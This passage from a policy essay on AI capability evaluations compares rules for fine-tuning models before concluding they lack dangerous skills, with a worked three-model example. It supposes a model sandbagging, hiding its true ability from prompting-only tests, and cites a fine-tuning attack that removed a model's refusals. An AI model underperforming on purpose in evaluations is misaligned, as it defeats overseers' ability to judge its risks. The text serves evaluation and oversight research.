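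The new safeguards may also lower scores. An agent without internet access can't download the tools that an attacker would have, and a run that a classifier halts looks like a failure unless the evaluator records why it stopped. Counting such runs as failures would repeat the mistake of counting refusals that way. UK AISI sensibly wants network controls fine enough to keep the test realistic, though these take more engineering than cutting the connection.

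### Training a model that stays with its developer

A fine-tuning API gives outside evaluators more independence than any other current arrangement, because they choose the data, start the training and test the result. Public versions usually aren't good enough, since the developer may screen out examples that a dangerous-capability test needs. Evaluators would need an unfiltered version that also goes beyond the supervised training METR was limited to with GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could clearly offer unfiltered fine-tuning through an interface, and that this is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

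Using an API exposes the evaluators' own material to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside evaluation needs privacy on both sides, partly because evaluators have to protect the test questions they hold back. If a developer sees the training tasks, it could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make that model's score less meaningful. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards for remote evaluations that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. One option is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes data without revealing it to the machine's owner. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools are not yet efficient or convenient enough for reliable large-scale use.

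Alternatively, the developer can run the training for the evaluator. The evaluator specifies the data, the method, the prompt formats and the amount of training, then tests the finished model through an ordinary interface. No one outside the developer needs access to the training system, and the evaluator benefits from the developer's best tools. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss came close to this, although OpenAI designed the training itself.

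It is hard to trust a company to fine-tune its own model for an evaluation. A company that wants a low score has a reason to train badly, and an honest one may choose a poor recipe, which can leave the model worse than before. The evaluator could ask for the training records. It could also add examples of a harmless skill that the model lacks to the training data, then check that the model has learned it. Apollo Research proposes that an independent party review sensitive internal material and publish only its conclusion. This would work well here, provided the reviewer could recognise a training run made with too little effort.

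Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could avoid both problems if they had full access to its training systems. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. An employee who works on elicitation can fine-tune a model with the company's software. An outsider with equal access could therefore meet any reasonable fine-tuning requirement without the weights leaving the company.

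The arrangements so far are much narrower. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who was accompanied on site by OpenAI and worked on company devices. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators were not free to say what was missing.

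On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may see, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Training a model is not on the list. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, six Apollo researchers will be able to query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed models, periods and claims.

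The agreements deal with whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them, so they don't directly test what a model could help a criminal do. METR's agreement covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and does allow elicitation experiments. The agreements also give evaluators more time. Apollo has four months and Transluce has six weeks, with a further eight planned, whereas outsiders had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.

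Critics say OpenAI has retreated from its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messaging (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four chosen evaluators as credible partners but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's.

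Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a wider, lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and depend on the companies they examine. Requiring fine-tuning could increase that dependence, since evaluators would need more from a company and have more to lose by displeasing it.

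An unfiltered API currently looks like the best of these arrangements for supporting a claim that a model lacks some ability, because the evaluator decides how much effort to put into eliciting it. Developer-run training is easier to start right away. Embedding evaluators with the developer would give them better tools than either, but no published agreement yet gives an evaluator control of a training run.

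### What the European Commission can demand

The EU can compel companies to give access to their models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations.

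For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including access to source code. The article does not mention weights or fine-tuning, but its wording on other means is broad enough to cover an unfiltered fine-tuning service. The Commission could reasonably argue that it needs such a service to test a claim that a model lacks a capability when attackers can train that model. A provider could answer that prompting a helpful-only version is sufficient and less risky. No such dispute appears to have reached a court.

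A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate a model before release, so the Commission may get access only after the public does. It would also need people who already have training tasks, because building the tasks takes months, even with an order for access.

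## Possible rules and how each would decide

Even with access to a model, a regulator or developer needs a rule for how much testing is enough before a low score supports the claim that the model lacks a capability. Published guidance often mixes several such rules in one document, so stating them separately makes them easier to compare.

Let P be the best score evaluators reach by prompting a helpful-only model with good tools, F the best score they reach after task fine-tuning, and T the danger threshold. Let M be a safety margin in points. A model counts as near the threshold if it scores within w points below T.

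| Rule | What evaluators must do | The inability claim stands if |
|---|---|---|
| Universal fine-tuning | Prompt and fine-tune every model | Both P and F are below T |
| Prompting accepted | Prompt only | P < T |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Prompt every model; fine-tune it too if outsiders will be able to train it, or if P ≥ T − w | Every score obtained is below T |
| Safety margin | Prompt, then add the margin | P + M < T |
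| Report and justify | Use any method, and publish it with reasons | No fixed test; readers judge the reasons |

### Who proposes or practises each rule

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that all leading AI companies should test versions of their models fine-tuned for particular dangerous tasks, such as designing a novel bioweapon. When the post appeared, only OpenAI had committed to this, and the author found limited public evidence that it had followed through. One commenter, who had been on a team that began work on dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled colleagues agreeing then that fine-tuning would come eventually. Almost three years later, the commenter said, it was still not the norm.

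Few people defend prompting alone as a general rule, though evaluators often rely on it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Redwood Research comes closest, since it accepts prompting a helpful-only model if the evaluator can show that sandbagging is unlikely.

OpenAI used a conditional rule for gpt-oss, in which the type of release and the model's distance from the threshold both affected how much testing OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in the model card that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. But it fine-tuned only for biology and cybersecurity, and its framework also tracks AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was not close to the "High" level in self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

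Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), relies on distance alone. The company runs preliminary tests and uses fine-tuning and agent tools only if those tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability.

METR proposed a safety margin in its 2024 example protocol, and the EU code requires one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation scores as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins.

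NIST's voluntary guidelines come close to a report-and-justify rule, because an organisation may depart from them if it documents why its own method works just as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives the most detailed account of what such a report should contain.

### Three models and one threshold

Suppose the threshold T is 60, and evaluators test three invented models on the same dangerous tasks. Model A is open-weight and scores 50 with prompting and 62 after task fine-tuning. Model B has the same scores, but its developer keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning API. Model C is also closed and scores 15 with prompting and 25 after fine-tuning. The margin M is 15 points, and a model counts as near the threshold if it scores within 15 points of T.

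| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Models fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal fine-tuning | Flags | Flags | Clears | 3 |
| Prompting accepted | Clears | Clears | Clears | 0 |
| Conditional, by type of release only | Flags | Clears | Clears | 1 |
| Conditional, by type of release or nearness | Flags | Flags | Clears | 2 |
| Safety margin of 15 | Flags | Flags | Clears | 0 |

Flagging a model here means that its developer cannot defend the release by arguing that the model lacks the capability. B's developer could still release it with monitoring and filters, but A's developer could not rely on these because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

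A rule that accepts prompting wrongly clears A. The evaluators see a score of 50 and stop, but an attacker who trains the published model gets a 62. The same rule clears B correctly only while outsiders cannot train B. If the developer estimates a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights, the chance over three years is about 14%, so clearing B relies partly on the company's security.

A fine-tuning API would also end that protection. In a policy brief, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 10 training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. It concludes that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The experiment broke down refusals but didn't teach a dangerous skill, so it doesn't show that a customer could raise B from 50 to 62. It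 does show that "closed" is too broad a category for a conditional rule, which should depend on whether outsiders can train the model.

Universal fine-tuning flags A and B, though it spends as much on C as on either of them, and C scores only 25 after fine-tuning, far below the threshold. If B's weights are secure, flagging B is also a false alarm about outside attackers. But evaluators don't know C's fine-tuned score until they train it. If C had been sandbagging and its true score were 65, prompting would still give 15, and every other rule with a fixed test would clear it. Fine-tuning C therefore gives some protection against hidden ability, though a short run on a few good demonstrations would probably give much of that protection for less money.

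A margin of 15 points gives A and B an adjusted score of 65 and C one of 30. This rule flags A and B and clears C, the same outcome as universal fine-tuning, without any training. The result depends on the size of the margin. A's true gain from fine-tuning was 12 points, but any margin below 10 would have cleared A.

### How to choose a margin

According to METR, a developer has to make three judgements before comparing a score with a threshold: how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, how capable an agent would have to be to cause one, and how much margin to add to the measured score for what the model could do after more elicitation or further scaling. The size of the margin depends on the decision the developer is making. If it plans to publish the weights, for example, the margin has to allow for fine-tuning by others.

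METR doesn't apply this adjustment to a plain percentage. A gain of 12 points means different things for a model that starts at 15 and one that starts at 85, so METR wanted a scale that rises smoothly with ability. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, with each level about four times as long as the one below. The evaluator adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon H in hours:

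H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all of the shortest tasks and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of those at the next four levels, and fails everything longer. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If the evaluator expects more elicitation to add half a level, the horizon doubles to about 3.4 hours, and the evaluator compares that adjusted figure with the threshold. METR admits that nobody has verified by experiment that the scale behaves smoothly.

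An evaluator needs some basis for choosing the half level. METR tried to supply such numbers in its GPT-4 study, but the two main results lead to opposite decisions about A. Adding the 26 points from OpenAI's post-training gives 76 and flags A, while adding the 8 points from METR's own improvements gives 58 and clears it. An evaluator with a finished product would naturally choose the 8, because A has already had the basic training that produced most of the 26, and would therefore wrongly clear A. METR says the study allows only "very approximate estimates" of performance after more elicitation.

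Other margins don't need such data. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting the threshold well below human expert level, for instance halfway to it, especially for models whose weights will be public. If expert level were 60 in the example, the working threshold would be 30, which would again flag A and B and clear C. This rule is simple and probably safe for a model like A. But nothing in the method shows that halfway is the right distance, and the rule would flag a model that scored 35 and could never exceed 40.

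The same margin may also have to cover several kinds of error. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers set safety buffers in months or in "effective compute" (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power). Part of the buffer covers progress between rounds of tests, so that a model doesn't cross a threshold unnoticed. Another part has to cover chance. If A's 50% came from a test of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%, almost as wide on each side as the whole 15-point margin. METR advises evaluators whose interval includes the threshold either to rerun all the tasks until it no longer does, with a correction for stopping early, or to treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that uses one buffer to cover progress, chance and missed elicitation has a much smaller margin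 than it claims.

Evaluators can check a margin after the fact. METR asks them to declare that their margin is sufficient, and suggests comparing the projected performance with what agents built on the model later achieve. Over several models, this would show whether 15 points was usually enough. The comparison would come too late for the first few models, and for a closed model the developer would hold most of the data. Without such a record, or at least one comparable model that someone has fine-tuned, a margin is little more than a guess, and the developer has a commercial reason not to choose a generous one.

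### Who decides that a model is near the threshold

Conditional fine-tuning costs less than a universal rule because it doesn't require fine-tuning models like C. Like NIST's advice to start with cheap tests, it depends on a reliable first score. If poor prompting had given A a score of 35, a rule based only on closeness to the threshold would not have required fine-tuning A either.

A better preliminary test would be easier than the real task, so that a model that failed the test would probably fail the task too. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model does worse than science undergraduates on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problems. Advising someone through the same problems in a real laboratory is much harder, so the low score is strong evidence that the model can't do it. A score above the undergraduates' would be inconclusive and would call for further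 testing. Poor prompting could still produce a misleadingly low score, though mediocre prompts matter less on an easy test.

A developer that chooses w after seeing the score can always place its model outside the band. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts define and agree on capability thresholds when they design the test, rather than debate them during the evaluation. The same should apply to the band below the threshold.

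Practice can be far from this, as OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss shows. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's plans for the fine-tuning experiments and asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence holistically. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. METR suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that used them.

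Publishing the thresholds would not remove all discretion. METR's protocol recommends that a developer often pause and build better tests when its model reaches a threshold of concern. It warns that the developer would then be under intense pressure to build tests that give the result it wants. To counter this, it proposes scrutiny by independent experts. The framework with the two-stage procedure has a similar gap. The review that quotes it gave it half marks for elicitation, because the company lists its techniques without showing that they match what threat actors could do.

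A condition based on the type of release is much harder to manipulate, because anyone can check whether a company is publishing a model's weights or selling a fine-tuning service. It is harder to see how well a company secures private weights, so a rule that relies on that security needs someone outside the company to examine it.

### Fine-tuning in name only

A developer can obey a universal rule without learning what its model can do. It could train A for an hour on general science questions, see the score rise from 50 to 52, and report that the model stayed below 60 after fine-tuning. UK AISI's blue team made a similar mistake in good faith when it trained Oak on the wrong tasks and cleared it.

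METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments is the clearest public case of an outsider checking whether a fine-tuning run was good enough. OpenAI first sent reviewers a draft of its method, descriptions of the training data, and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to train on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3, which was near the "High" level, had beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. A model that improved on it could therefore reach "High", so training that left out this skill might have missed the most important result.

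METR reports that OpenAI then added to the training set protocols into which o3 had deliberately introduced errors. OpenAI also corrected the test, an earlier version of which had overstated performance, and reran all the models. By its own count, OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR considered all four urgent recommendations on elicitation complete. The model's failure to match the experts on ProtocolQA is better evidence because the training set included this data.

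OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Despite these limits, a reviewer who sees the training data before the run can ask for changes, instead of only doubting the final score.

A rule could also set a standard for the result instead of the procedure. The standard in METR's protocol is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the test tasks. If a second team could do so with a week of ordinary fine-tuning, the first run was inadequate, however much time or money the developer spent on it. This standard is harder to meet with a token effort than a minimum number of examples or hours. But it requires a second team with the necessary access, which few evaluators have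 for closed models. For an open-weight model, anyone could be the second team, but only after the weights are released.

Even a serious run measures the model only as it was at release. A commenter on the post that argues for universal fine-tuning pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, partly because people keep building better scaffolds. The author agreed about scaffolding, but said companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. A rule could at least require developers to test any specialised version they have already built, which would take little extra work.

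### Whether disclosure changes decisions

A duty to report lets evaluators choose the method that suits the model, which is attractive while methods are changing quickly. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues shows what the duty might involve. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns full, half or no credit on each. The three on elicitation cover which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, and what the evaluators did to bring out the model's abilities. For half credit on the last, a report must list the methods used in each test, including any fine-tuning. For full credit, it must also describe the training data, how the evaluators designed their prompts, and the limits on time and computing.

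Under the standard, developers can omit details that would help an attacker if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the report. The standard's questions are concrete so that vague answers earn no credit. But the standard covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet it even if the report's evaluations are highly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws.

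Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion about the model wrong. All three were published before the standard, so they show what companies disclosed without it, and later reports may be better.

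Readers can sometimes correct a report if it discloses enough. The o3 report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it also disclosed that each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden real progress. But this correction came after OpenAI had released o3. Companies usually publish these reports alongside the model, after making the decision that the reports are supposed to justify.

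Disclosure may still affect decisions in advance if a company tests more carefully because it expects critics to read the results. Reed and colleagues didn't study this effect, and no published work appears to have compared release decisions with and without a duty to report. METR's review of gpt-oss is weak evidence at best. It led OpenAI to change its experiments before the release, but METR gave its advice in private, and the one urgent request that OpenAI only partly met was for a public explanation of its thresholds.

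The three-model example shows where a duty to report is weakest. A's developer could publish its prompts, its score of 50 and its reason for not fine-tuning, perhaps that the model had already received thorough general training. Within weeks, an outside team could train A, reach 62 and prove the developer wrong, but nobody could recall the weights. B's developer could publish the same report and still withdraw or restrict the model if the claim proved false, but no outsider could train B to find out. A duty to report would work better in both cases if the developer had to submit the report before release to someone with the power to ask for another test. The EU code's pre-release reports to the AI Office partly meet this condition.
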